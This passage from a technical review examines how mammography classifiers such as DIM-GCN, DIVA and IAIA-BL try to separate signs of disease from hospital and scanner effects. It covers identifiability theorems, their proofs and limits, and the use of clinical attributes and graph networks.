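The safeguards against signs of disease entering $z$ are even weaker. The irrelevant encoder receives the whole mass, and the decoder could rebuild the mass from $z$ as easily as from $a$ and $s$. Reducing the classification and attribute errors requires some signs of disease in $a$ and $s$, and the KL term discourages a second copy in $z$. But a sign that the classifier has not yet learned to use could end up only in $z$. The classifier would then lack that sign at a new hospital, where it receives only $a$ and $s$. This would make it less sensitive but would not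 give it a shortcut.

Unlike DANN, which uses a domain classifier, DIM-GCN has no term that directly penalises hospital information in $a$ and $s$. A simple test for this information would be to train a separate network to predict the hospital from $a$ and $s$, as Tsue and colleagues did with their classifier's features. Neither version of the DIM-GCN paper reports this test.

### The reconstructed images

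As evidence of separation, Wang and colleagues show images that the decoder rebuilt from different groups of latent variables. Reconstructions from $a$ and $s$ mainly show the mass, while those from $z$ show the outline of the breast, the chest muscle and normal glandular tissue, without the mass. In some crops, $z$ also reproduces white dots from the imaging equipment. Within the disease features, $a$ mainly captures the shape and density of the mass, and $s$ captures texture and what they call "global context".

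Four of the example images are held-out validation images from the training hospitals. The others come from DDSM, which the model had not seen. The DDSM images have no reconstructions from $z$ because the irrelevant encoder has no part for that hospital, so the examples can't show whether $z$ would capture the effects of an unfamiliar scanner.

The white dots are encouraging because they are an obvious artefact and ended up in the right group. But a few selected images can't show how often this happens. Reconstructions also emphasise features that change many pixels, so a faint trace of the scanner could be invisible in the picture and still affect the diagnosis. It is worrying that $s$ includes "global context", because much of the scanner's effect would appear in the overall look of an image.

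Rebuilding an image from only one group of features also has a technical problem. The decoder needs values for the missing groups, and a neutral value such as zero may never have occurred in training. Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues (2019) gave this explanation for holes in some of the partial reconstructions in *DIVA*. They also ran a more informative test on images of handwritten digits. They kept the features for rotation and line thickness but swapped in the digit features from an image of another digit. When they decoded the result, the digit changed but the angle and thickness stayed largely the same. An equivalent test for DIM-GCN would put a mass from one hospital into the image style of another and check whether the predicted diagnosis stayed the same.

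### DIVA: a third group for everything else

DIVA is the closest earlier design, and Wang and colleagues used it as one of their comparisons. It has three encoders, for domain features $z_d$, class features $z_y$ and remaining variation $z_x$. $z_x$ can hold variation unrelated to either the diagnosis or the hospital, such as the arrangement of normal tissue. In DIM-GCN, that variation has to go into $z$, although the graph shows $z$ as an effect of the hospital.

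DIVA also makes the prior for $z_y$ depend on the class, so benign and malignant cases would have different priors. This fits the idea that disease produces the features more closely than DIM-GCN's approach, which uses a single normal prior for $a$ and $s$. Two extra classifiers predict the domain from $z_d$ and the class from $z_y$. Like DIM-GCN, DIVA uses only one encoder and one classifier after training. Ilse and colleagues describe the rest of the loss as a regulariser.

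*Domain Shift in Computer Vision models for MRI data analysis* (2020) argues that DIVA's priors limit the capacity of each group and so force the model to divide information among the groups. But DIVA's class and domain terms have very large weights. In their blood cell experiment, Ilse and colleagues gave the class term a weight of 75,000 and the KL terms a final weight of 1. At that ratio, the KL penalty for using a shortcut would be negligible compared with how much the shortcut helps the classifier.

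For that experiment, Ilse and colleagues treated ten malaria patients as ten domains, because the colour of stained cells varies between patients. Reconstructions from $z_d$ showed mainly the cell's colour, those from $z_x$ its shape, and those from $z_y$ the position of the parasite. A new network trained to detect infection from $z_d$ or $z_x$ was no more accurate than always predicting the more common label, apart from rounding. With $z_y$, it was more accurate for all ten patients. This is better evidence than the reconstructions that $z_d$ and $z_x$ did not contain class information, though accuracy is an insensitive measure when 81% to 90% of cells have the same label. They did not test whether the patient could be identified from $z_y$.

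The average AUC on unseen patients was 0.958 for DIVA, 0.954 for DANN and 0.952 for ordinary training, and these differences are within the standard error. DIVA's gain was clearer on rotated digits, where it averaged 97.2% accuracy at unseen angles, compared with 94.3% for DANN. Rotation is an easier domain to separate because it applies to every digit in the same way.

DIVA can also learn from images without diagnoses. When Ilse and colleagues left out one patient whose cells were stained similarly to the test patient's, the AUC was 0.719. Adding that patient's images without labels raised it to 0.794, and adding the labels raised it to 0.933. This could be useful in mammography because hospitals have many images without biopsy results, but the gain depended on having images from a domain similar to the new one.

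### Separating a mass from the tissue over it

DIM-GCN extends DAE-GCN, a 2021 model from the same group. DAE-GCN divided an auto-encoder's features into disease-related features and others, used both to rebuild the image, and passed only the disease-related features to the classifier. It also used a graph network to predict the clinical attributes. DIM-GCN adds the variational framework, with a prior and normalisation layers specific to each hospital.

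The group's next model, DAB-Net, separates a mass from normal tissue that hides it. Wang, Gao and colleagues describe it in *Disentangling Disease-related Representation from Obscure for Disease Prediction* (2022). They make training images by blending pictures of a mass and of glandular tissue. Each pixel of the blend is a weighted average, so with a weight of 0.7 on the mass, a mass pixel of 0.8 and a gland pixel of 0.6 give 0.74. One branch of the decoder then has to recover the original mass, and another the original glands. The classifier uses only the mass features.

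Because the two original pictures are available, DAB-Net's loss can directly measure whether each branch recovered the right one. DIM-GCN can't be checked this way without images of the same breast from two hospitals' scanners. DAB-Net improved the AUC on obscured masses by 3.9% to 4.4%. However, its blends only approximate real X-rays, where overlapping tissues both absorb radiation and usually look brighter together than either does alone. A weighted average always lies between the two.

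### CROCODILE: direct penalties on the unwanted features

*CROCODILE* (Carloni, Tsaftaris and Colantonio, 2024) separates features in chest X-rays without reconstructing the image. The model has one branch that predicts diseases and another that predicts which dataset an image came from. Within each branch, an attention mechanism gives every part of the feature map a weight $A$ between 0 and 1. The weights $A$ select the features the branch should use, which Carloni and colleagues call causal, and $1-A$ selects the rest, which they call spurious.

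Two terms in the loss directly train the model to separate disease features from spurious ones, which DIM-GCN encourages only indirectly. The first trains the spurious features to give every disease the same score, so they should contain no useful information about the diagnosis. The second adds spurious features from other images in the batch to the current image's causal features and requires the prediction to stay correct. If the spurious features capture how the scanner affects the image, this resembles showing the classifier the same lung imaged at a different hospital.

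Further terms connect the two branches. One trains a small network to match the causal features for disease with the spurious features for the dataset, and vice versa. This assumes that features that identify pneumonia should be useless for identifying the image's source. Another term adds prior medical knowledge about which findings cause others.

Carloni and colleagues trained on three public datasets and tested on a fourth, MIMIC-CXR, with 365,737 images. The table gives the average AUC over eight findings and the label "no finding".

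| Model | New images from the training datasets | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet50 | 0.730 | 0.647 |
| Disease branch only | 0.841 | 0.754 |
| CROCODILE without the terms linking the branches | 0.843 | 0.755 |
| CROCODILE | 0.839 | 0.761 |

Most of the improvement over ResNet50 comes from the disease branch, which does not use the dataset labels, and this improvement is just as large on the training datasets. The domain branch, the linking terms and the medical knowledge together add only 0.007 on the unseen dataset, and the results have no standard errors, so they give little support to the idea that modelling the source of the images helps.

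### Separation in mammography since 2025

Recent work in mammography often starts from a large pretrained encoder instead of training a complete auto-encoder. *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025) keeps the weights of such an encoder fixed and trains a small network on its features. One method it tests for this network is FADES, designed to make classifiers fair to different groups of people. FADES divides the features into those relevant to the domain, those relevant to the task and those relevant to neither.

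FADES has three explicit terms to keep the groups separate. Total correlation measures how strongly a set of features depend on one another and is zero if they are independent. Conditional mutual information measures how much information one variable gives about another when a third is known. An adversarial loss, like DANN's, penalises features that can be used to predict the domain. FADES therefore acts directly on hospital information, whereas DIM-GCN acts on it only through its KL and variance terms.

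The method also tries to keep features that are related to both the domain and the diagnosis. This suits mammography, where real signs of cancer such as calcifications can be more common at some hospitals than at others. But if a fixed encoder loses a fine calcification, no later network can recover it.

Researchers still use the variational approach outside mammography. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) splits the latent variables into a part shared by all domains and a part specific to each.

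Complete separation may not be necessary for good results at new hospitals. In their 2026 benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues mapped the features of five encoders for images from EMBED and VinDr-Mammo, using UMAP, a method that places images with similar features close together on a two-dimensional map. The two datasets were visibly distinct for all five encoders, including the two strongest ones designed for mammography. One of these, MaMA, had the best AUC for density on unseen datasets and the clearest grouping by density. Its features contained information about both the dataset and the breast, but a linear classifier can give the dataset information a weight close to zero. The map can't show whether it does, so finding out how much separation a classifier needs requires testing it on images from unseen hospitals.

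## When the separation can be proved

DIM-GCN's loss does not directly penalise hospital information in the disease features, but Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about when disease and hospital information must separate. The theorem concerns identifiability, which means that the observed data determine the latent variables up to a stated kind of transformation. If the latent variables are identifiable, every model of the assumed form that perfectly fits the data separates disease from hospital information in the same way. Otherwise, one model can separate them while another mixes them and fits just as well.

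### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose two latent variables produce an image. The first, $s$, describes how sharp the margin of a mass is, and the second, $z$, how much the scanner softens edges. They are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now mix them:

$$s'=\frac{s+z}{\sqrt2},\qquad z'=\frac{s-z}{\sqrt2}$$

The mixed variables are also independent and normal, with the same mean and standard deviation. A decoder that receives $s'$ and $z'$ can compute $s$ and $z$ and produce the same image. Both versions of the model therefore give every image the same probability, so collecting more images can't show which is right.

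*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses a rotation like this one to show that an ordinary VAE is not identifiable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general result. Any set of two or more independent latent variables can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that each new variable depends on all the old ones, while their joint distribution stays the same. This holds even for uniform variables, whose joint distribution a rotation would change.

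The result means that methods that learn from images alone can't be guaranteed to separate the factors without further assumptions about the model and the data. To test such methods in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models of six kinds on seven sets of simple images with known factors. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated models without using the true factors.

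DIM-GCN has more information than these methods, because each training image comes with a hospital, a diagnosis and clinical attributes.

### How hospital labels help

In the example, suppose $s$ has variance 1 at both hospitals, while $z$ has variance 1 at hospital 1 and 4 at hospital 2, where staff use a wider range of scanner settings. The mixed variables $s'$ and $z'$ then have a correlation of −0.6 at hospital 2, so a model that requires its latent variables to be independent within each hospital can no longer use them.

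A change in means alone is less informative. If the only change at hospital 2 were that the mean of $z$ rose from 0 to 3, $s'$ and $z'$ would still be independent there, with means of 2.1 and −2.1. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when normal variables change only in their means, some rotation always remains possible. DIM-GCN also requires $s$ to have the same distribution at every hospital, so the shift in the mean of $s'$ would rule out this mixture.

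Their main theorem also covers curved mixtures. The amount of variation it requires depends on the number of sufficient statistics, the functions of a variable through which its distribution changes. For a normal variable, the statistic is the variable itself if only the mean changes, and its square if only the variance changes around a mean of zero. If the mean and variance both change, there are two statistics, the variable and its square. With $n$ latent variables and $k$ statistics for each, the theorem requires at least $nk+1$ different values of the side information, such as $nk+1$ hospitals.

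Two variables with changing means and variances need five values. In a simulation with five groups of data, the model of Khemakhem and colleagues recovered both variables up to a rotation and a change of sign, while an ordinary VAE did not separate them well. In a larger test with five latent variables and 40 groups of 1,000 samples, the average correlation between true and recovered variables was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them.

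Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, applied this idea to prediction in new domains. They divide the latent variables into those that cause the label and those that are only correlated with it, and prove that the two groups can be separated if the training domains differ enough. They tested this on simulated data from three and five domains, keeping the total number of samples the same. The table gives the average correlation between the true and recovered variables.

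| Training data | Variables that cause the label | Other variables |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with domains ignored | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Three domains | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Five domains | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Knowing the domains clearly helped. But the variables that matter for prediction were the harder ones to recover, even with five domains.

### The theorem for DIM-GCN

In the model of Sun and colleagues, the latent variables produce the label. With biopsy labels, the disease produces the features instead, so Wang and colleagues needed a new theorem. Informally, it states that if the hospitals differ enough, and benign masses differ enough from malignant ones, then any two models that fit the training distributions perfectly assign the same information to $a$, $s$ and $z$.

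The formal version assumes that each latent variable has a distribution from an exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution. For a group $u$ with $q_u$ variables and $k_u$ statistics per variable,

$$p(u\mid o)=\prod_{i=1}^{q_u}\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k_u}T_{ij}(u_i)\,\Gamma_{o,ij}+B_i(u_i)-C_{o,i}\Big)$$

Here $o$ is the diagnosis $y$ for the groups $a$ and $s$, and the hospital $d$ for $z$. The functions $T_{ij}$ are the sufficient statistics. The parameters $\Gamma_{o,ij}$ are their weights, and only these weights and the normalising constants $C_{o,i}$ change with the diagnosis or hospital. The image and the attributes are functions of the latent variables plus independent noise:

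$$x=f_x(a,s,z)+\varepsilon_x,\qquad A=f_A(a)+\varepsilon_A$$

The theorem then needs four conditions:

1. The characteristic functions (Fourier transforms) of the noise distributions are nonzero almost everywhere, as they are for normal noise.
2. The functions $f_x$ and $f_A$ are bijective, so different latent values never give the same noise-free image or attributes.
3. The statistics of each variable are linearly independent, so none of them is redundant.
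4. The matrix of differences $\Gamma^z_{d_l}-\Gamma^z_{d_1}$ between hospitals has full column rank, and so do the matrices of differences between diagnoses for $a$ and for $s$.

Under these conditions, take any second model, marked with tildes, that gives the same distribution of images, attributes and diagnoses at every training hospital. For each group $u$, there is an invertible matrix $M_u$ and a vector $b_u$ such that

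$$\tilde T^u(\tilde u)=M_u\,T^u(u)+b_u$$

In the theorem, "disentangled" means that the statistics of $z$ in one model are an invertible affine function of the statistics of $z$ in the other, with nothing from $a$ or $s$ mixed in. Variables within a group can still be mixed with each other. For example, one model could have separate variables in $z$ for blur and contrast, while another has two variables that each combine both. This wouldn't affect the diagnosis, because the classifier doesn't use $z$.

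### How the proof works

The proof starts by removing the noise from two models that produce the same distribution of images. In each model, this distribution is the convolution of the noise-free distribution with the noise distribution, and a Fourier transform turns the convolution into a product. The noise factor is the same in both products and almost never zero, so it cancels, and the two models must also have the same noise-free distribution.

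The logarithm of the noise-free density is a sum. Write $\bar x$ for the noise-free image and group the terms by what they depend on:

$$\log p(\bar x\mid d,y)=h(\bar x)+\Gamma^a_y\cdot T^a(a)+\Gamma^s_y\cdot T^s(s)+\Gamma^z_d\cdot T^z(z)-c_y-c_d$$

Now compare hospital $l$ with hospital 1 for the same image and the same diagnosis. Everything that doesn't depend on the hospital cancels, which leaves

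$$(\Gamma^z_{d_l}-\Gamma^z_{d_1})\cdot T^z(z)=\log\frac{p(\bar x\mid d_l,y)}{p(\bar x\mid d_1,y)}+\text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both models, apart from the constant. Each additional hospital therefore gives one linear equation for the unknown statistics of $z$.

Suppose there are two unknown statistics, and the equations for one image are $T_1+2T_2=4$ and $3T_1+T_2=7$. The only solution is $T_1=2$ and $T_2=1$. With a third unknown statistic, the same two hospital differences would leave infinitely many solutions, which the full column rank condition rules out.

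Subtracting across diagnoses instead of hospitals removes $z$ and leaves a sum of terms for $a$ and $s$. The attributes depend only on $a$, so the same subtraction applied to them gives an equation for $a$ alone. Subtracting that equation from the sum leaves only the terms for $s$. A result from Sun and colleagues then shows that the matrices $M_u$ are invertible.

### Three hospitals and two diagnoses

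The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. With $m$ hospitals there are $m-1$ differences, so full column rank requires

$$m-1\ge q_zk_z$$

Wang and colleagues' experiments use three training hospitals, which give two differences. These are enough for one normal variable whose mean and variance both change, or for two variables with one statistic each. A benign or malignant label has two values, so it gives only one difference, which is enough for one statistic in $a$ and one in $s$.

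This is far too few for a realistic model. DIM-GCN has to predict ten yes/no attributes of shape, margin, lobulation and spiculation from $a$ alone. If $z$ contained ten normal variables with changing means and variances, it would have 20 statistics and the theorem would require 21 hospitals. Combining hospitals with diagnoses doesn't help, because three hospitals and two diagnoses make six groups of images but still give only three distributions of $z$ and two of $s$.

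The count is an interpretation of the printed condition, and both versions of the paper give the hospital matrix $m$ rows instead of $m-1$. But Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the appendix of the 2023 version, where they write that the number of hospitals must exceed the dimension of $z$ and the number of disease categories must exceed the combined dimension of $a$ and $s$. Two categories are too few, because $a$ and $s$ each have at least one dimension.

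They reply that three hospitals and a binary label were enough in practice, since DIM-GCN did almost as well on unseen hospitals as on familiar ones. This reply has some merit. The rank condition is sufficient for separation, but nobody has shown that it is necessary, so the model may work even when the condition isn't met. The simulation by Sun and colleagues also suggests that recovery improves gradually as domains are added.

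Even the single equation from a binary label is more useful than it looks. For a noise-free image, it gives

$$\log\frac{p(\bar x\mid\text{malignant},d)}{p(\bar x\mid\text{benign},d)}$$

which is all the evidence the image contains about the diagnosis. Under the model's assumptions, this number is the same at every hospital. So the data can determine the right diagnostic score without determining $a$ and $s$ individually. However, ERM with unlimited data would learn the same score, because the model assumes that cancer is equally common at every hospital. In this idealised case, the theorem gives DIM-GCN no advantage over ERM on images like those in training.

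The experiments also provide some support. With DDSM as the unseen dataset, training on two hospitals gave AUCs of 0.881 to 0.887, depending on the pair, and training on all three gave 0.892. A variant without the hospital-specific layers reached 0.861 on DDSM, although it did slightly better than the full model on the training hospitals. This suggests that modelling hospital effects helps. But AUC measures diagnostic performance, which can be high even if the model hasn't recovered the latent variables. Testing the theorem's claim would require simulated mammograms with known latent variables, similar to the simulated data Sun and colleagues used.

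Wang and colleagues also suggest finer disease labels, such as cancer stage. Benign masses and four stages of cancer would make five categories, enough for four statistics in each of $a$ and $s$.

### Results that need fewer domains

A more general theorem by Sun and colleagues gets more equations from each domain. It assumes a hidden common cause with $R$ possible values, which affects both groups of latent variables. With at least $R$ domains, the count becomes

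$$mR-1\ge\max(q_sk_s,\,q_zk_z)$$

In mammography, the hidden cause might be whether an exam was for screening or diagnosis. Three hospitals and two exam types would then be enough for five statistics in each group instead of two. The exam types must affect the features differently, and the hospitals must have different proportions of each. Five is still a small number, and Sun and colleagues name the number of domains required as a possible drawback of their approach.

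Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, go further by using only one training domain. They prove that, under certain conditions, fitting the training data identifies the features that cause the label, and that this limits the error on new domains. Their proof can't use differences between hospitals, so it must rely on other assumptions. Their model also assumes that these features cause the label, so the result does not carry over directly to biopsy labels.

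### Assumptions about disease and attributes

DIM-GCN's graph assumes equal cancer rates, but the proof doesn't depend on this, because it always compares images with a known diagnosis.

The graph also rules out manifestation shift, which is a more serious limitation. If one hospital finds tumours earlier, for example, the terms for $a$ and $s$ no longer cancel in the proof's comparison between hospitals. A model that fits such data under DIM-GCN's assumptions may have to attribute some real differences between tumours to the scanner.

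The attributes cause a different problem. Ten yes/no answers have at most 1,024 combinations, while $a$ is continuous, so $f_A$ can't be bijective. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their theorem extended to discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that identification may still be possible in that case, but proving this would require a different argument.

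For DIM-GCN, this gap mainly affects the split between $a$ and $s$. The separation of hospital effects from disease doesn't depend on $f_A$, because the equations for $z$ don't use the attributes. But without the attribute equations, the differences between diagnoses would have to determine the statistics of $a$ and $s$ together, which makes a binary label even less adequate.

The trained model also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem gives each variable in $a$ and $s$ its own distribution for each diagnosis. In training, DIM-GCN uses one normal prior for all cases and relies on the classifier for the link to the diagnosis. The theorem requires the joint distribution for malignant cases to be a product of separate distributions, but the one implied by this training setup generally is not.

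### From the training hospitals to a new scanner

The theorem applies to a perfect fit, which takes unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the guarantee of Khemakhem and colleagues does not specify how many samples are needed. Their larger simulation used 40,000 samples to recover five variables. When DDSM was the unseen dataset, the three private training sets contained 2,089 crops in total.

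More data might not be enough either. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a VAE finds the right solution in the limit of infinite data if its encoder can represent the correct distribution of the latent variables given the image. Their guarantee doesn't cover DIM-GCN, whose encoder can't do this for ambiguous images, such as a mass with a soft edge, because it encodes disease and hospital features independently.

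Even a perfect fit would establish the result only for the training hospitals. It extends to a new hospital only if the same function $f_x$ produces the images there and the new scanner changes only the distribution of $z$. If the scanner's processing software does something that no training scanner did, the training data don't determine how $f_x$ should represent it. The theorem also concerns the latent variables that generated an image, while the diagnosis depends on what the relevant encoder extracts from that image. The proof doesn't constrain that encoder's output for unfamiliar images.

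For each new image, Sun and colleagues' method searches for the values of $s$ and $z$ with which the decoder best reproduces the image, rather than relying on an encoder. It then predicts the label from $s$. The search can account for an unfamiliar look through $z$, provided that the decoder can reproduce that look. DIM-GCN can't run this search because it discards its decoder after training.

They also derive a limit on how much the correct prediction for one image can differ between two domains in their model:

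$$\big|E_1[y\mid x]-E_2[y\mid x]\big|\;\le\;\max|g'|\cdot\max|\pi_x'|\cdot\mathrm{Var}_1(s\mid x)$$

Here $g(s)$ is the expected label given the features, and $\pi_x(s)$ is the ratio of the two domains' probabilities for $s$ given the image. The last factor is the remaining uncertainty about $s$ given the image. If the image determines $s$, the limit is zero and the correct prediction is the same in both domains. For a mass with an ambiguous soft edge, the uncertainty is large, so the correct probability of cancer may depend on which scanner took the image.

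## Using clinical attributes to guide what the model learns

A benign or malignant label contains very little information about a mass. For example, a spiculated cancer and a round cancer with an indistinct margin have the same label. A network can therefore predict the training labels correctly from many different patterns, including the look of images from a particular scanner. If the network also has to predict the shape and margin that a radiologist recorded for each mass, fewer of those patterns are enough to get the right answers.

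### Why shape and margin might transfer

Average brightness, contrast and noise depend directly on the detector and the manufacturer's software, while shape and margin depend on where the edge of a mass lies and what it looks like. Suppose a mass has a brightness of 0.8 and the tissue around it 0.4, and another manufacturer's software changes these to 0.6 and 0.5. The contrast drops from 0.4 to 0.1, but the outline stays in the same place, and any lines radiating from the mass are still there. An encoder that has to predict "spiculated" for images from both manufacturers does better if it responds to these lines rather than to brightness.

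Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) argue in *IAIA-BL* that a network is more likely to generalise if its reasoning resembles a radiologist's, because radiologists judge features that reflect how lesions develop in breast tissue.

Shortcuts are also less useful for predicting attributes than for predicting cancer. In the earlier two-hospital example, knowing only the hospital gives an AUC of 0.80 for cancer but 0.65 for spiculation, because the share of spiculated masses differs less between the hospitals than the share of cancers. An AUC of 0.65 is still better than chance, so attribute labels alone can't guarantee that the encoder ignores the scanner.

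A scanner that softens edges can make a circumscribed margin look indistinct, and shrinking an image can erase fine spicules. Attribute labels, unlike biopsy results, are also open to annotation shift.

### Extra outputs and bottlenecks

The simplest way to use attributes is multi-task learning, which adds an output for each attribute to the same encoder that serves the diagnosis. With $R_{\text{cls}}$ for the error on the diagnosis and $R_k$ for the error on attribute $k$, training minimises

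$$R_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\sum_k R_k$$

All of these errors influence the encoder's weights. The software can leave out the margin error for images with no margin label, so a hospital that doesn't record margins can still contribute images. After training, the developer can delete the attribute outputs.

Multi-task learning encourages the encoder to represent the margin, but it doesn't require the classifier to use it. The features can also describe the scanner, and the classifier can use both.

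A concept bottleneck model first predicts the clinical attributes from the image, then predicts the diagnosis from those attributes alone. If the predicted attributes contain no information about the hospital, the diagnosis can't depend on the hospital. A radiologist can also check the predicted attributes. If the model labels a margin indistinct but she thinks it is circumscribed, she can change that value and see how the predicted probability of cancer changes.

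The bottleneck also discards any sign of disease that the attributes don't cover, such as texture. DIM-GCN's classifier also receives the microscopic features $s$, so it is not a bottleneck model.

A bottleneck can also leak information about the hospital. Its attributes are usually numbers rather than words, so a network could output 0.71 for "irregular" at one hospital and 0.74 at another. If the network learns the attributes and the diagnosis together, this difference can help it predict cancer whenever cancer rates differ between the hospitals. Training the attributes first and then freezing those weights prevents the diagnosis loss from reinforcing the difference.

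### Prototypes in IAIA-BL

IAIA-BL is a bottleneck model that predicts the margin by comparing a mass with examples from its training set. Its encoder, a standard network called VGG-16, turns a crop into a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 features at each. A prototype is also a list of 512 features, copied from one position in a training image with a known margin. With $d$ for the squared distance between a prototype and the features at one position, their similarity is

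$$\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, identical features have a similarity of 9.2, features at a squared distance of 1 have 0.69, and those at 9 have 0.11.

For each prototype, IAIA-BL averages the nine highest similarities in the grid, whereas ProtoPNet, the general-purpose network it builds on, uses only the highest. The final version of IAIA-BL has prototypes for three kinds of margin (four circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated) and scores each kind with a weighted sum of the prototypes' similarities. A radiologist can check whether the matched patches really are alike.

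The probability of cancer depends only on the three margin scores, here $c$ for circumscribed, $i$ for indistinct and $s$ for spiculated:

$$P(\text{malignant})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{-16c-10i+6s-155}{100}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns log odds into a probability. Ten more points for "spiculated" multiply the odds of cancer by 1.8, and ten more for "circumscribed" divide them by 5. Ten more for "indistinct" divide them by 2.7, which is odd because radiologists regard an indistinct margin as suspicious. Moffett and colleagues, in their 2025 test of IAIA-BL, also describe indistinct margins as raising the model's estimate of the risk. Both could be true if masses that score higher for "indistinct" usually score lower for "circumscribed". Gaining ten points for "indistinct" and losing ten for "circumscribed" multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.8.

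Barnett and colleagues fitted this formula only after training the margin scores, so the malignancy labels couldn't distort them. On 75 test images, the formula had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a VGG-16 that could use anything in the crop. Radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer reached 0.91, although they had more information than the networks.

The bottleneck also leaves out many masses. Of the 1,136 images from Duke, 579 showed an obscured margin and 41 a microlobulated one. Barnett and colleagues excluded the obscured group because an obscured margin is a poor guide to malignancy, and the microlobulated group because it was too small. IAIA-BL therefore has no suitable margin category for 55% of the Duke images.

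### Guiding the prototypes to the margin

Barnett and colleagues first trained a plain ProtoPNet on mammograms. It was highly accurate on validation images, but it used parts of the image that had nothing to do with the margin. They therefore asked a radiologist to mark, on a few training images, the parts of the margin that justified its label.

For such an image, let $m$ be 0 at the marked pixels and 1 everywhere else, and let $S_j$ be the map of similarities to prototype $j$, with $S_j^{\uparrow}$ for the same map enlarged to the size of the image. The fine-annotation loss for one image is

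$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{same margin}}\|m\odot S_j^{\uparrow}\|_2+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other margins}}\|S_j\|_2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two maps pixel by pixel. If the mass is spiculated, the first sum penalises spiculated prototypes for matching anything outside the marked spicules. The second penalises circumscribed and indistinct prototypes for matching anything at all. For images without fine markings, the loss uses the box around the lesion instead.

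To test the result, Barnett and colleagues defined activation precision. They took the 5% of pixels most similar to a prototype of the correct margin type and calculated the share inside the relevant region. When that region was the box around the lesion, IAIA-BL scored 0.94 and ProtoPNet 0.51. When it was the part of the margin the radiologist had marked, IAIA-BL scored 0.41 and ProtoPNet 0.24. The guidance kept IAIA-BL's strongest responses on the lesion, but most of them were still outside the marked part of the margin.

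### The graph in DIM-GCN

Spiculated masses are usually irregular, and oval masses are often circumscribed. The graph convolutional network in DIM-GCN's attribute branch uses such patterns. Each layer computes

$$H'=\text{LeakyReLU}(B\,H\,W)$$

$H$ has one row of numbers for each attribute, and $W$ contains weights that the network learns. $B$ determines how much the other attributes influence each attribute. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, here 0.2.

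*Multi-Label Image Recognition with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2019) presents this method for photographs, where a surfboard usually appears with a person but most people appear without one. The calculation of $B$ starts with counts from the training set. Here are invented counts for 200 masses, with the total for each attribute in brackets.

| | Irregular | Spiculated | Ill-defined |
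|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular (100) | – | 36 | 45 |
| Spiculated (40) | 36 | – | 8 |
| Ill-defined (50) | 45 | 8 | – |

Dividing each row by its total gives conditional frequencies. For example, 36 of the 40 spiculated masses are irregular, so the frequency of "irregular" given "spiculated" is 0.90.

| Given | Irregular | Spiculated | Ill-defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | – | 0.36 | 0.45 |
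| Spiculated | 0.90 | – | 0.20 |
| Ill-defined | 0.90 | 0.16 | – |

Next, Chen and colleagues drop every link below 0.4, because rare combinations may be noise and exact frequencies may differ between training and test images. Three links remain. "Irregular" links to "ill-defined", and both "spiculated" and "ill-defined" link to "irregular". Finally, they give each attribute a weight of 0.8 for itself and split the other 0.2 among its links. Without this step, the rows can become too similar to tell the labels apart, and the method did worse on a large collection of photographs.

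In DIM-GCN's first layer, $H$ simply marks which row belongs to which attribute, so with three attributes it can be the identity matrix and $BHW$ equals $BW$. Suppose the encoder describes a mass with two numbers, one for how jagged its outline is and one for how clearly lines radiate from it. With invented weights $W$,

$$BW=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0&0.2\\0.2&0.8&0\\0.2&0&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.8&-0.4\\0.4&2.4\\1.2&-1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

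LeakyReLU shrinks the two negative numbers to −0.08 and −0.32. If the network has only this one layer, each row is now a classifier for one attribute. To get a score for "spiculated", the software multiplies the jaggedness by 0.4 and the line strength by 2.4 and adds the results.

For example, a mass with a jaggedness of 2 and a line strength of 0 scores 3.6 for "irregular" and 0.8 for "spiculated", and its probability of being "spiculated" is 0.69. Without the graph, the weights for "spiculated" would be 0 for jaggedness and 3 for line strength, so the score would be 0 and the probability 0.50. With the graph, the jagged outline, which is evidence for "irregular", also raises the probability of "spiculated".

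This happens because the two classifiers share some of their weights. The software never feeds the predicted probability of "irregular" into the prediction of "spiculated". With the formula as printed, the "spiculated" classifier uses weights from the "irregular" classifier, but not the reverse. This is surprising because, in these data, a spiculated margin makes an irregular shape almost certain, while an irregular shape makes a spiculated margin only moderately likely.

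After training, $B$ and $W$ are fixed, so the graph produces the same classifiers for every image. An ordinary output layer could have the same weights. Any benefit must therefore come from how the graph guides training, for example by letting a common attribute such as "irregular" help the model learn a rarer one.

DIM-GCN's graph has twelve nodes:

- Shape: circle, oval, irregular
- Margin: circumscribed, obscured, ill-defined
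- Lobulation: lobulated, not lobulated
- Spiculation: spiculated, not spiculated
- Diagnosis: benign, malignant

The last two are the labels that the whole model predicts, rather than clinical attributes. Wang and colleagues added them so that the graph could learn which combinations of attributes go with each diagnosis. As a result, the attribute branch can also put information about the diagnosis into $a$, and an improvement from adding the graph may not come from shape and margin alone.

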